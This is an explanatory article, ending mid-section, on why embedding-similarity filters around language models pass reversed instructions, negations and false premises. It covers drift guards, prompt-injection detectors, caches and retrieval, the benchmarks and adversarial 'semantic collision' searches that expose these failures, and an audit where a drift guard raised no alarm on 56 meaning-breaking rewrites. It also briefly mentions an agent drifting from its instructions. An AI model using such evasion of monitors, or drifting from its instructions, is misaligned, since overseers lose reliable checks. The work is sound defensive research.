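# Hidden contradictions and false premises that pass semantic-similarity filters and mislead language models

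## What a similarity filter compares and what it cannot see

The instructions "withhold the study drug" and "administer the study drug" differ by one word and require opposite actions, but software that compares texts by meaning can rate them as nearly identical. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) tested such a pair, concerning trial participants who report chest tightness, on a similarity check from a working AI system. The pair scored 0.9608 out of a maximum of 1. The check accepted anything above 0.60, so the reversed instruction passed.

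A similarity filter accepts, rejects, reuses or retrieves a text based on how similar it is to another text. Developers place these filters around large language models because comparing two texts as lists of numbers takes far less computation than calling a model a second time. A text can pass the filter and still contradict the text it resembles, contradict itself, or assume something false, and the language model may then act on it. This problem has no standard name. Researchers who study stored answers, agent monitoring, document retrieval, misleading questions and attacks on chatbots have each encountered part of it, and they mostly use their own terms.

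### Embeddings, cosine similarity and thresholds

An encoder is a model that turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding. *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025), a work on automated grading, gives the usual length as 768 to 4,096 numbers. Training moves the embeddings of related texts closer together, so "cat" ends up nearer to "dog" than to "car", even though "cat" and "car" are spelled more alike. What counts as related depends on the training task, as *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) stresses, and many encoders give a sentence and its negation similar embeddings.

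The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides out the lengths of the two vectors, so only their directions matter. For the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24, each vector has length 5, and the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, about the score of the study-drug pair. The scale runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (a right angle) to −1 (opposite directions). Opposite instructions can score close to 1, as the study-drug pair shows, so a score of −1 should not be read as "opposite meaning".

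A cosine pools everything in the embedding into one number. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, work out the consequence for an idealised embedding in which one block of numbers, *c*, holds the property of interest and another block, *z*, holds the rest, such as topic and style. For texts *i* and *j* the cosine becomes

(*c*ᵢ · *c*ⱼ + *z*ᵢ · *z*ⱼ) / (√(‖*c*ᵢ‖² + ‖*z*ᵢ‖²) √(‖*c*ⱼ‖² + ‖*z*ⱼ‖²))

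Suppose two instructions have the same topic and style, represented by a shared component *z* of length 7, but opposite decisions, represented by components of length 1 with *c*ⱼ = −*c*ᵢ. Their cosine is (49 − 1)/50 = 0.96, so completely reversing the decision lowers the score by only 0.04. Real embeddings are harder to work with because they don't separate these components so cleanly, and *z* can't simply be discarded. Li and colleagues were writing about social science, where researchers use distances between embeddings to measure novelty, creativity or bias. They use the term "Proxy Presumption" for the habit of relabeling a convenient geometric quantity as the thing one wanted to measure. Frias applies the criticism to filters.

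A filter turns the cosine into a decision by means of a threshold, the fixed value at which the decision changes. Frias read these thresholds from a production system and from installed software, including LlamaIndex and LangChain, two widely used libraries for building applications on language models:

| Component | Threshold (cosine) | Decision that rests on it |
|---|---|---|
| Drift guard in a production agent system | 0.60 | Is the rewritten instruction still the same instruction? |
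| LlamaIndex answer evaluator | 0.80 | Is the answer correct? |
| Semantic cache | 0.80 | May the system reuse a stored answer? |
| LangChain redundancy filter | 0.95 | Is the document redundant? |

A keyword search found 36 more candidates. Frias opened 11 of them and confirmed that nine were similarity filters, with thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95.

The same cosine value can mean different things for different encoders. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, applied a threshold of 0.8 to the same 1,379 sentence pairs with six encoders. One encoder scored 17.5% of the pairs at or above the threshold and another scored 84.5%, while human raters gave 24.5% of the pairs a similarity of at least 0.8. Tacheny then fitted, for each encoder, an increasing function that converts its cosines to the human rating scale. Among pairs accepted at a threshold of 0.8, the share that people also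 rated as highly similar was 29% to 73% before the conversion, depending on the encoder, and 79% to 86% after it. The conversion helps in choosing a threshold, but it cannot correct a reversal that scores higher than a paraphrase, because an increasing function never changes the order of two pairs.

Let *k* be a stored text, *q*⁺ a text that agrees with it and *q*⁻ a text that does not. If cos(*k*, *q*⁻) is at least as large as cos(*k*, *q*⁺), any threshold low enough to admit *q*⁺ also admits *q*⁻. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about stored answers and adds a broader one from information theory. An encoder compresses text and may discard whatever distinguishes the agreeing text from the disagreeing one. If it does, the data processing inequality implies that no later calculation on the two embeddings can recover the difference. Only testing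 a particular encoder can establish whether it has discarded that difference.

### Four uses of a similarity filter

In the study-drug case, the filter accepted a text because it was close to an approved one. A drift guard applies a similar test to an agent, a language model that carries out a task over many steps. It compares the current wording of an instruction with the original and raises an alarm when the cosine similarity drops too far. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) applies this comparison to prompt injection, which is input text that tries to replace the model's intended instructions. The detector compares a suspect prompt with its clean counterpart and treats a larger cosine distance as a larger shift in meaning. Because it tests only for distance, a harmful text that stays close to the benign one gets through.

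Other filters reject prompts that are close to known attacks. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes how these filters are usually built. Operators collect attack prompts from public repositories and security exercises, store their embeddings in a database, encode each incoming prompt with the same encoder, and flag it if its similarity to a stored attack exceeds the threshold. The filter doesn't compare prompts with benign text, but wording an attack like an ordinary request can still help it pass, because it may then lie far from every attack in the database.

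Similarity filters can also flag legitimate texts. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, examined a filter that scores overlap in wording instead of comparing embeddings. It flags an e-mail agent's reply that repeats too much of the messages the agent retrieved, since a self-copying instruction would cause such repetition. Xiao planted a harmless arithmetic instruction and counted a reply as dangerous only if two later agents performed the arithmetic. With one of the two models Xiao tried, the filter missed 8 of 19 dangerous replies. It also flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies, 68 of which answered users who had asked for a quotation or a reused template.

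A semantic cache answers a new query with the saved answer to a similar earlier one. If the cosine similarity between the two queries reaches a threshold, the user gets the saved answer and the language model never runs, so it cannot catch a query that resembles an earlier one but needs a different answer. *SemanticALLI* (2026), on a system for business analytics, describes the typical case of two similar prompts that differ in a single critical entity. *KGCache* (2026) treats embedding similarity as a retrieval signal that cannot by itself establish that two queries have the same intent. *Beyond Query Similarity* (2026) proposes keeping explicit contradictions out of the similarity score, so that a high score cannot outweigh them. Deduplication also treats close texts as the same, but it deletes one of the two documents, which removes any disagreement between them from the collection.

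Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, uses similarity to choose what the model reads. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks*, Russo, Bombini and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for engineers who have to consult European railway specifications, one of them 701 pages long. The system cuts the documents into passages, finds those relevant to a question and inserts them into the prompt. Many retrievers of this type return the few closest passages, however low their similarity scores. An outdated or contradictory passage about the right subject enters the prompt if it ranks high enough, and it may displace the correct one. The model does at least read the passage before it answers, and the railway assistant displays its passages beside each answer so that an engineer can check them.

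### Three kinds of conflict

"Administer the study drug" conflicts with a reference text, the original instruction. Anyone who holds both texts can find the conflict by comparing them.

An input can also conflict with itself. No response can satisfy a request for a summary of at most fifty words that quotes a given two-hundred-word paragraph in full, and this conflict can be found without a second text. An input can also conflict with the facts. The question "Who first climbed the Matterhorn, the tallest mountain in the Alps?" has a false premise, since Mont Blanc is the tallest. The false claim sits in a subordinate phrase, so a reader or a model can easily answer the question without addressing the claim.

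A similarity filter compares two texts, so it can detect a conflict with a reference text but not a false premise or a contradiction within a single text. Even a perfect score, equal to 1 exactly when two texts mean the same thing, would catch only the study-drug reversal. The Matterhorn question and a faithful paraphrase of it would correctly score 1, though the premise is false in both. The impossible summary and its paraphrase would also score 1. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which the queries contain no error. Two users ask for the tallest mountain in the Alps and the cache matches their questions, but the stored answer wrongly names the Matterhorn.

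A perfect similarity score would help with all three conflicts if someone had already checked the reference text for truth and consistency, because a new text with the same meaning would also be true and consistent. But there is rarely a checked reference text that matches a user's question.

A similarity filter also does not take permission into account. A reply that repeats a confidential message word for word may be what one user is entitled to and a leak in another setting. Xiao states formally that identical visible transcripts can require different decisions under different policies, so a classifier whose only input is the transcript must get one of them wrong.

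### Similarity, equivalence and truth

Similarity is a matter of degree, whereas two texts are either equivalent or not. They are usually defined as equivalent if each entails the other, meaning that the truth of one guarantees the truth of the other. Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SECA*, illustrate the difference between similarity and equivalence with school algebra. Changing 2p to 3p in "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" barely alters the wording, but the correct answer drops from 12 to 8. "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" is equivalent to the 2p question but looks less like it. Token-Jaccard, a simple measure of lexical overlap, divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the total number of distinct words across both. The 2p and 3p questions score 0.80 (8 of 10 words), while the 2p question and its paraphrase score 0.67 (8 of 12).

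Questions are neither true nor false, so entailment between them needs some interpretation. Liang and colleagues ask a language model to check five conditions: the two prompts must entail each other, and the new one must add no information, omit nothing essential, preserve the meaning and have the same correct answer. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) also defines equivalence as entailment in both directions. Some of its searches first narrow the candidates with a cosine threshold, because they produce thousands of prompts and checking each for entailment would take too many model calls. The entailment test then makes the final decision. This is a sensible way to combine the two tests, but most of the filters described above stop after the cosine step.

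Unlike equivalence, similarity above a threshold is also not transitive, so A can be similar to B, and B to C, without A being similar to C. Two steps that each score 0.95 can end at a text whose cosine similarity to the original is only 2 × 0.95² − 1 = 0.805. An agent that repeatedly rewrites an instruction and compares each version only with the previous one can therefore drift far from the original without the filter flagging it.

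Truth is separate from both similarity and equivalence. Two equivalent statements are either both true or both false, but knowing that they are equivalent is not enough to determine which. Natural language inference (NLI) models, which label a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral, come closer to testing equivalence than cosine similarity does, but they too only compare the texts with each other.

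SECA's own attacks contain no contradiction. They mislead the model while preserving the prompt's meaning. The attacker may only reword a multiple-choice question. One language model proposes rewordings, a stronger one discards those that fail the equivalence test, and the search keeps whichever make a chosen wrong option more probable. Liang and colleagues used 347 questions on which every target model had initially favoured the correct option. Within 30 trials per question, Llama-3-3B gave a wrong choice with a faulty explanation on 80% of the questions when they were reworded, against 48% with the original wording. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the figures were 37% and 10%. Both models are small. Some attacks may also have changed the meaning, since two human annotators agreed with only 77% and 68% of the equivalence judge's approvals in a comparison. Later work found similar weaknesses in newer systems.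 Sharma and colleagues report that rewording a question reduced GPT-5-mini's faithfulness to a supplied passage by up to 50%, and *REALISTA* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) elicited hallucinations from reasoning models. A perfect equivalence filter would correctly let through every truly equivalent rewording, because the fault lies in the model that answers.

### Measuring how often a filter fails

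Most of the experiments report one of three figures. Six invented rewrites of a trusted instruction illustrate how these figures differ. Three are faithful paraphrases, with cosine similarities to the original of 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95. The other three reverse its meaning and have similarities of 0.90, 0.96 and 0.98.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. With paraphrases as the positive cases and reversals as the negative ones, there are nine possible pairs. The paraphrase scores higher in only one of them (0.95 against 0.90), so the AUROC is 1/9, or 0.11. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average, and a perfectly reversed ranking would give 0. AUROC is a fair test of the encoder because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but for the same reason it poorly predicts how a filter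 with a fixed threshold will behave.

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. At a threshold of 0.80, the filter accepts two of the three paraphrases and rejects none of the three reversals, so its balanced accuracy is (2/3 + 0)/2 = 0.33. A filter that accepts everything scores 0.5. Plain accuracy would overstate that filter's performance, because it would score 98% if 98 of 100 incoming texts were faithful.

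Attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. All three reversals pass the filter. If the language model then acts on two and rejects the third, the attack success rate is 2/3, even though the filter missed all three.

Experiments define a successful attack differently. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026), which studies prompt injection detection, counts an attack as successful only if the model visibly does what the attacker asked. Quoting the injected text or warning about it does not count. The SECA figures use a more lenient rule, under which a question counts as broken if any one of 30 trials succeeds. Under that rule, an attack with a 10% chance of working on each independent trial would have a success rate of about 96% (1 − 0.9³⁰).

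A score's AUROC depends heavily on the labels used to compute it. Xiao proves that a score can perfectly detect whether texts copy a source and still have any AUROC from 0 to 1 for predicting what later agents do with those texts.

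## Encoder tests on negated and reversed sentences

Adding "not" to a sentence usually reverses its truth but changes its embedding only a little. Researchers have measured this by comparing a sentence's embedding with those of its negation and a paraphrase, and by having search models choose between two documents that differ in a negation. Others have searched for reversed sentences that a similarity model still rates as close to the original. Most encoders do poorly on these tests, though some newer ones do better. Embeddings appear to hold more information about negation than cosine similarity uses.

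### Why a reversal changes an embedding so little

Encoders learn what words mean largely from the words around them. "Increased" and "decreased" appear beside the same nouns and numbers, so encoders give them similar representations even though they are opposites. *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (Blagec, Xu and colleagues, 2021) attributes the high similarity scores of sentence pairs in which a word is swapped for its antonym to this way of learning.

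Developers also judge encoders by how well their cosines match human ratings of similarity, and those ratings depend mostly on whether the texts share a topic. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) describes the scale used in the Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark, a widely used collection of rated sentence pairs. On a version of the scale that runs from 0 to 1, 0 means that two texts have different topics, 0.2 that they share a topic, 0.6 that they are roughly equivalent but differ in something important, and 1 that they are completely equivalent. "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" have the same topic and nearly the same grammar, and the scale doesn't specify how to rate negation. An encoder can therefore match the ratings well and still score the two sentences as similar.

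People may have the same bias when asked a vague question. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) warn in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that raters may call two sentences "similar" because only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. They recommend asking raters whether the change preserves the meaning.

The third reason is dilution. A reversal may alter one word in twenty, and the other nineteen also shape the embedding. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, points out that a single swapped word affects the similarity score less as the text gets longer. Some researchers compensate by comparing only a window of 15 words around each change. In modern encoders, a "not" can influence how the model represents every other word in the sentence, so dilution isn't inevitable. But the model learns this only if training rewards it, and many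 training sets contain few pairs that differ only in a negation.

In the earlier calculation, opposite decisions on the same topic scored 0.96. The invented example here adds a paraphrase and uses three coordinates, which stand for an instruction's topic, polarity (do it or don't), and wording, in that order.

| Text | Topic | Polarity | Wording | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.990 | 0.14 | 0 | 1 |
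| Reversal | 0.990 | −0.14 | 0 | about 0.961 |
| Paraphrase | 0.882 | 0.14 | 0.45 | about 0.893 |

All three vectors have a length of almost exactly 1, so each cosine is close to the sum of the coordinate products. For the reversal, that sum is 0.980 − 0.020 = 0.960, and dividing by the exact lengths gives 0.961. The paraphrase keeps the polarity, but its different wording lowers the cosine by almost 0.11, so any threshold that admits the paraphrase also admits the reversal. This example is only illustrative, and real embeddings have no coordinate labelled "polarity". Experiments are needed to determine whether, and how often, real encoders rank a reversal above a paraphrase.

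### Comparing a sentence with its negation

In a study published in 2019, Blagec and colleagues trained several kinds of embedding model on 1.7 million biomedical articles. Their best single model agreed well with expert ratings of 100 sentence pairs (correlation 0.82). They then compared the average cosine similarities of three small sets: 11 pairs that the experts had rated highly similar, 13 pairs with a negation and 7 pairs with an antonym.

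In all six models, both contradictory sets scored higher on average than the truly similar pairs. For the model with the best correlation, the averages were 0.65 for the similar pairs, 0.93 for the negated pairs and 0.97 for the antonym pairs. The gap was much smaller in some other models. One version of fastText, which builds sentence embeddings from word embeddings, averaged 0.971, 0.979 and 0.989. Blagec and colleagues did not test for statistical significance because the sets were so small, and part of the gap may come from lexical overlap, if the contradictory sentences share more words than the similar ones. All six models predate the transformer-based encoders that most systems now use. Still, the result shows that a model's similarity scores can correlate well with experts' ratings and fail to separate agreement from contradiction.

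Cao ran a larger comparison on eight newer general-purpose encoders. A program negated the first sentence of each rated pair, usually by adding or deleting a "not". Cao then checked whether the original sentence was closer to its negation or to the other sentence in the pair.

One example was the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", which the dataset pairs with the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Human raters gave the pair a similarity score of 0.96. Cao tested nine encoders on the headline, its paraphrase and a negated version. Eight scored the negated version as closer to the original than the paraphrase, in one case by 0.94 to 0.82, and the ninth gave both 0.95.

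Results across the full dataset are less extreme. When people had rated the similarity of two sentences below 0.2, the original was closer to its negation than to the other sentence in 99% of cases. That is hard to call an error, because a negation shares more with the original than an unrelated sentence does. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation was closer in 52% of cases. For pairs rated above 0.8, the nearest in the data to true paraphrases, the other sentence was closer in 77% of cases.

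A filter with a fixed threshold can do much worse than that ranking suggests. The negated sentences scored between 0.6 and 1 with all eight encoders and in every group. If a filter used one of these encoders and accepted anything above 0.60, as the drift guard that Frias tested did, it would have accepted practically all of them. A higher threshold would reject some negations but also some paraphrases, because their score ranges overlap.

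Cao also used a harder test, SemAntoNeg, in which a negation and an antonym can cancel out. For example, "The door is not closed" means much the same as "The door is open". The encoder has to pick the correct paraphrase from three candidates, so guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. The eight newer encoders averaged 58.6%, and two older ones averaged 33.3%.

### Ranking documents that differ in a negation

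Retrieval differs because it matches a short query to a much longer document. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) opens with a case from Google Search. A user who asked what to do during a seizure received a list that included holding the person down and putting something in their mouth. The list came from a university hospital's page, where it was a list of things *not* to do.

The NevIR benchmark contains 2,556 pairs of documents averaging about 113 words. The two documents in a pair are nearly identical except for a negation or exclusion. In one pair, the first document says that steel replaced nickel in coins everywhere except the United States and Canada, and the second says that it replaced nickel in those countries too. Crowd workers wrote two queries for each pair, one that only the first document answers and one that only the second answers. Only the first document in the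 coin pair answers "What countries did not replace nickel with iron alloys in the 20th century?" Workers could not use a word that appeared in only one of the documents, so a search model could not succeed just by matching that word.

A model passes a pair only if it ranks the right document first for both queries. Random guessing would pass 25% of the time. Three people each tried ten pairs and got every one right.

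The results depend heavily on how a model compares the texts. A bi-encoder embeds the query and the document separately and then compares the embeddings, as a similarity filter does. A cross-encoder processes the two texts together and outputs a score. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the original tests, obtained nearly the same scores, and added newer models. Some of these were general language models that received both documents in a prompt and ranked them.

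| Model | How it compares query and document | First NevIR test | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Counts shared words, giving rare words more weight | 2023 | 2.0% |
| DPR | Bi-encoder | 2023 | 6.8% |
| multi-qa-mpnet-base-dot-v1 | Bi-encoder | 2023 | 11.1% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Bi-encoder | 2025 | 22.6% |
| Random order | None | 2023 | 25% (expected) |
| GritLM-7B | Bi-encoder | 2025 | 39.0% |
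| MonoT5-3B | Cross-encoder | 2023 | 50.6% |
| jina-reranker-v2 | Cross-encoder | 2025 | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | Language model orders the documents | 2025 | 70.1% |
| o3-mini | Language model orders the documents | 2025 | 77.3% |

DPR, a widely used bi-encoder, scored 6.8%, far below chance, because a model must rank the documents correctly for both queries to pass a pair. A model that completely ignores the negation puts the same document first for both queries, so it gets one right and one wrong and fails the pair. It would score 0% even though half of its individual rankings would be correct. DPR's low score therefore shows insensitivity to the negation rather than a preference for the wrong document. Some bi-encoders did change the order between the two queries, but not reliably in the right direction. RocketQA got both queries wrong in about 20% of pairs and both right in fewer than 10%.

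Size alone did not solve the problem for bi-encoders. RepLlama, which has about seven billion parameters, scored 13.0%. GritLM-7B scored 39.0% and one version of Promptriever, another bi-encoder, scored 19.7%, although both are built on the language model Mistral-7B. GritLM is also trained to generate text, and van den Elsen and colleagues suggest that this may help, but they did not test it. The figures for language models date from 2025, and newer models may score higher.

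NevIR tests only whether a model can choose between two documents, not whether it can find either of them in a large collection. Van den Elsen and colleagues object that the benchmark has no baseline for ordinary queries about the same documents, so a low score could partly reflect unfamiliar text. In a real retrieval system, both versions of a document would probably rank near the top, since they match the query's topic equally well. A language model that reads both could still choose the right one, but it can't do so if the system passes on only the top document.

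Performance on one negation test is also a poor guide to performance on another. The large bi-encoder gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct picked the right paraphrase in 81.8% of the SemAntoNeg items in Cao's study but got only 19.0% of the NevIR pairs right. The two scores are not directly comparable, because NevIR requires two correct rankings and chance is lower. Even so, a developer who saw only the SemAntoNeg score would be far too confident about the model's performance on NevIR. The difference is consistent with dilution, because the negation in NevIR appears in a document of more than a hundred words.

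Weller and colleagues trained three models on negation using NevIR's own training pairs, and van den Elsen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025. The bi-encoder multi-qa-mpnet rose from 11.1% to about 50% on NevIR, and the cross-encoder MonoT5-base from 34.9% to above 70%, but both became worse at ordinary search. Van den Elsen and colleagues measured this with the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a query 1 point if the first relevant document comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on, with 0 if it comes below tenth place. The version of multi-qa-mpnet that did best on NevIR's validation data scored only 0.06. A version chosen to balance negation and ordinary search scored 0.20 and still got 48.9% on NevIR. After the training, the model sometimes failed to match an exact name in the query and preferred documents about other well-known people.

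The new skill did not carry over well either. Van den Elsen and colleagues tested the trained models on ExcluIR, a set of queries that exclude something, such as a question about Dutch flowers other than tulips. Training on either NevIR or ExcluIR improved results on the other only for the cross-encoder. The other models had apparently learned something specific to one dataset. Training on both datasets gave every model its best or nearly its best results on each.

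Cross-encoders and language models do better on these tests but are slower, because they have to process each query together with each document. A bi-encoder can embed each document once and reuse the embedding for every query. Search systems therefore tend to find candidates with a bi-encoder and reorder them with a slower model. Weller and colleagues conclude that this second stage is necessary for precise results on negation, but their scores show that it often isn't sufficient.

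### Searching for texts that fool a similarity model

The tests so far use sentences that people or simple programs wrote without trying to fool a particular encoder. An attacker can instead search for texts on which a similarity model fails.

This line of research began with attacks on other models. To test a classifier of film reviews, for example, researchers swap words for synonyms until the classifier changes its verdict. The test is fair only if the new review still means the same, so many attacks use a similarity model to check. Let *F* be the classifier, *S* the similarity score and ε the threshold. The attack counts the altered text *x*′ as a success if

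*F*(*x*′) ≠ *F*(*x*) and *S*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ ε

But *S* can be wrong. If the new text has a different meaning, the classifier's new prediction may be correct, and the error is in the similarity model. Morris calls such a text a second-order adversarial example. A first-order example preserves the meaning and fools the classifier.

To find second-order examples, Morris reversed the usual attack. The search replaces words with antonyms from a dictionary, uses a language model to discard substitutions unlikely in context, and keeps combinations that the similarity model still accepts. In the experiments, at least three words had to change. The attacker needs only the similarity scores, not access to the model's internals.

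Morris ran the search against the Universal Sentence Encoder, a common choice for this kind of check. The search changed a statement that two men are sitting into one about two women standing, and the new sentence had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the original. A film review with three words replaced by their opposites scored 0.92. Earlier attacks had used thresholds of 0.5 or 0.8 with this encoder, so both texts would have passed.

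Morris found first-order examples more than twice as often as second-order ones at any given threshold. This suggests that the encoder offers some protection, but the comparison overstates how much. The search for first-order examples replaced words with dictionary synonyms, which often change the meaning in context, and Morris counted its successes as meaning-preserving without asking readers. In the human study by Morris and colleagues, raters judged whether the texts from two published synonym attacks preserved the original meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages were 3.28 and 2.70, both below 4 ("agree"). When the team raised the similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar check, the success rate of one attack fell from over 80% to under 20%.

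A good score on ordinary pairs of texts doesn't show how a filter will handle edited ones. In Morris's study, the Universal Sentence Encoder distinguished paraphrases from other pairs with an AUROC of 0.83 on question pairs from the website Quora, but only 0.61 on PAWS, a dataset whose false paraphrases keep most of the original words but change the meaning. BERTScore, which compares texts word by word instead of through a single embedding, dropped less, from 0.76 to 0.66. Yet it was the weaker of the two under direct attack by the antonym search. Morris suggests that BERTScore works better when one or two words change and the sentence encoder when more do.

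A reversed sentence is still about the same subject as the original, but an attacker can also make unrelated text score as similar. Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) demonstrate this in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* and call such text a semantic collision. The attacker needs full knowledge of the model, including its parameters, and control over some of the text that the model will compare. The attacker starts with adjustable mixtures of words, uses the model's gradients to raise the similarity score, and then chooses actual words. To keep the result unrelated to the target, Song and colleagues removed the target's words and the words most similar to it from the vocabulary.

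Their unconstrained method produced gibberish, but it was very effective. In a dialogue system that chooses the best reply from a list, the planted text came first more than 99% of the time. In a search engine, inserting a collision moved about half of the irrelevant articles from ranks between 900 and 1,000 into the top ten. Two models that decide whether sentences are paraphrases accepted about 97% of the collisions. Both models read the two sentences together, which helps a lot with ordinary negation but gave no protection against an attacker who knew the model's parameters.

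A defender can remove most of the gibberish by rejecting texts to which a language model assigns low probability. Song and colleagues therefore also made collisions that read more naturally. These ranked first in the dialogue system about 86% of the time, but moved only 12% of the articles into the search engine's top ten. They were much harder to filter out. On one paraphrase dataset, a cutoff strict enough to catch 90% of them would also have rejected 95% of the genuine sentences.

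Each collision is fitted to a particular model, a weakness that ordinary reversals lack. Many collisions still worked on a second model built from the same pretrained model. However, none of those made for a BERT-based paraphrase model worked on one based on RoBERTa, a related model that was pretrained separately. An attacker who cannot inspect the filter would have trouble making collisions. Reversing an instruction doesn't require that access and can also happen by accident.

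### Is negation missing from the embedding or only from the cosine?

Embeddings may contain information about negation even though encoders often fail these tests. The tests compare embeddings by cosine similarity, and the information may have too little influence on that score. A different calculation on the same embeddings might recover it.

Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, tested this distinction on CLIP, a model that gives images and short texts embeddings in the same space. CLIP can find photographs that match a description, but it ranked photographs in almost the same order for "no dog" as for "a dog" (a rank correlation of 0.94). When the query named an object, a photograph that contained it outscored one that didn't 88% of the time. When "no" was added to the query, the photograph without the object should have scored higher, but it did so only about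 12% of the time, as one would expect if the "no" had no effect (100% − 88% = 12%).

To look for a trace of the negation, Alshehri and colleagues split the embedding **t** of a query into two parts:

**t** = **t**ₛ + **t**ᵣ

The first part, **t**ₛ, is the closest match to **t** built from the embeddings of the named objects alone. For a query about two objects *A* and *B*, it is a weighted sum of the embeddings of "a *A*" and "a *B*". The remainder, **t**ᵣ, must contain anything that "no", "or" or "neither" adds beyond such a sum. They then ranked the photographs again with **t**ₛ + λ**t**ᵣ. Setting λ to 1 gives the ordinary score, and larger values give the remainder more influence.

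For queries of the form "not *A*", amplifying the remainder raised the success rate from 12% to about 66%, where 50% is chance. The embedding contained a usable signal for negation, but the mention of the object had outweighed it. The difference between the embeddings of "not *X*" and "*X*" also had a broadly similar direction across objects (average cosine 0.62).

Amplification failed for "neither *A* nor *B*". The remainder on its own ranked the photographs correctly only 17% of the time, because it favoured photographs that contained the objects. Reversing its sign would turn 17% into 83%, but a system would first have to detect that the query contains "neither", and it could then apply the rule directly instead. Alshehri and colleagues do roughly this. They use CLIP only to estimate the probability *p* that an object is present, and for a negated query they rank by 1 − *p*. This ranked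 the photographs correctly 88.7% of the time, while five versions of CLIP trained further on negation, or on word order and relations, all stayed below 20%.

These results concern images and short queries about one or two objects, so they don't show what happens when both texts are sentences. Cao's proposed repair, which provides evidence for that case, leaves the encoder unchanged and gives more weight to the embedding dimensions that help separate negations from paraphrases.

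The calculation starts with triplets of an original text, a paraphrase and a negation. A cosine is a sum with one term for each dimension *k*. Subtracting the term in the original–negation cosine from the term in the original–paraphrase cosine gives that dimension's contribution to ranking the two correctly. In the toy example, the topic coordinate contributes 0.873 − 0.980 = −0.107, polarity contributes 0.020 + 0.020 = 0.040 and wording contributes nothing. The total is negative, so the reversal wins. Cao averages the contributions over the training triplets, divides them by the largest average to get *v*ₖ, and sets the weight of each dimension to

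*w*ₖ = exp(*a* *v*ₖ) / Σᵢ exp(*a* *v*ᵢ)

A larger value of *a* shifts more weight towards the helpful dimensions. The system then multiplies every embedding by these weights before computing the cosine. Tripling the polarity coordinate in all three vectors of the toy example is a simpler change that shows the effect. It lowers the reversal's cosine from 0.96 to 0.69 and raises the paraphrase's from 0.89 to 0.91, so the paraphrase now scores higher.

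On simple negations, the weights raised the average accuracy of the eight encoders from 77.3% to 81.9%, and the correlation with human similarity ratings fell by about one point. The same weights hardly transferred to SemAntoNeg, where the average rose from 58.6% to 61.0% and two encoders gained almost nothing. Weights learned from 200 SemAntoNeg examples worked much better, raising the average on the remaining items from 59.2% to 73.7%. Increasing the training set from 500 examples to 1,000 made no significant difference. Three larger encoders built on language models improved from 65.1% to 77.0%.

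The weights only rescale numbers already in the embedding, so the gain on new sentences must come from information the encoder had kept. The claim that embeddings cannot represent negation is therefore too strong, at least for these encoders and short texts. But the repaired encoders still gave wrong answers on about a quarter of the SemAntoNeg items. Cao recommends the weights only for tasks that depend on negation, and the original embeddings for tasks that depend on topic. A semantic cache or a document retriever depends on both, since it has to find a text on the right topic and reject one that says the opposite.

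## A drift guard that approved reversed instructions

An agent on a long task may rewrite its instructions many times, for example when it summarises its progress or passes part of the work to another agent. Any rewrite can change what the instructions require. In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) calls a gradual departure from the original intent "semantic drift". In Rath's example, a financial analysis agent slowly shifts from stressing risks to stressing opportunities without being told to.

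Rath proposes monitoring agents with an index of 12 measures, in which the cosine similarity between an agent's outputs over time carries a tenth of the weight. The drift guard that Frias audited in August 2026 uses cosine similarity alone. Frias cites Rath for the suggestion that embeddings detect subtle changes in meaning less well than people do. That support is weak because Rath inferred it from simulated workflows in which the group of measures containing cosine similarity declined by 45%, compared with 46% for the fastest-declining group.

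### What the guard approved

From the embeddings of the original instruction and the rewritten one, the guard computes

drift = 1 − cos(original, rewrite)

and raises an alarm if the drift exceeds 0.4, which means a cosine below 0.60. Changing "withhold" to "administer" in the study-drug instruction produced a drift of 0.0392, about a tenth of what the alarm requires.

Frias ran the guard on two sets of rewritten instructions. The first contained 26 edits that broke the meaning and 5 faithful rewrites. The second contained 30 such edits and 10 faithful rewrites. A language model wrote the second set in a separate session, without access to the first set or the guard's code.

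| Type of rewrite | Number | Cosine with the original | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the meaning | 56 | 0.832 to 0.9997 | 0 |
| Faithful | 15 | 0.869 to 0.993 | 0 |

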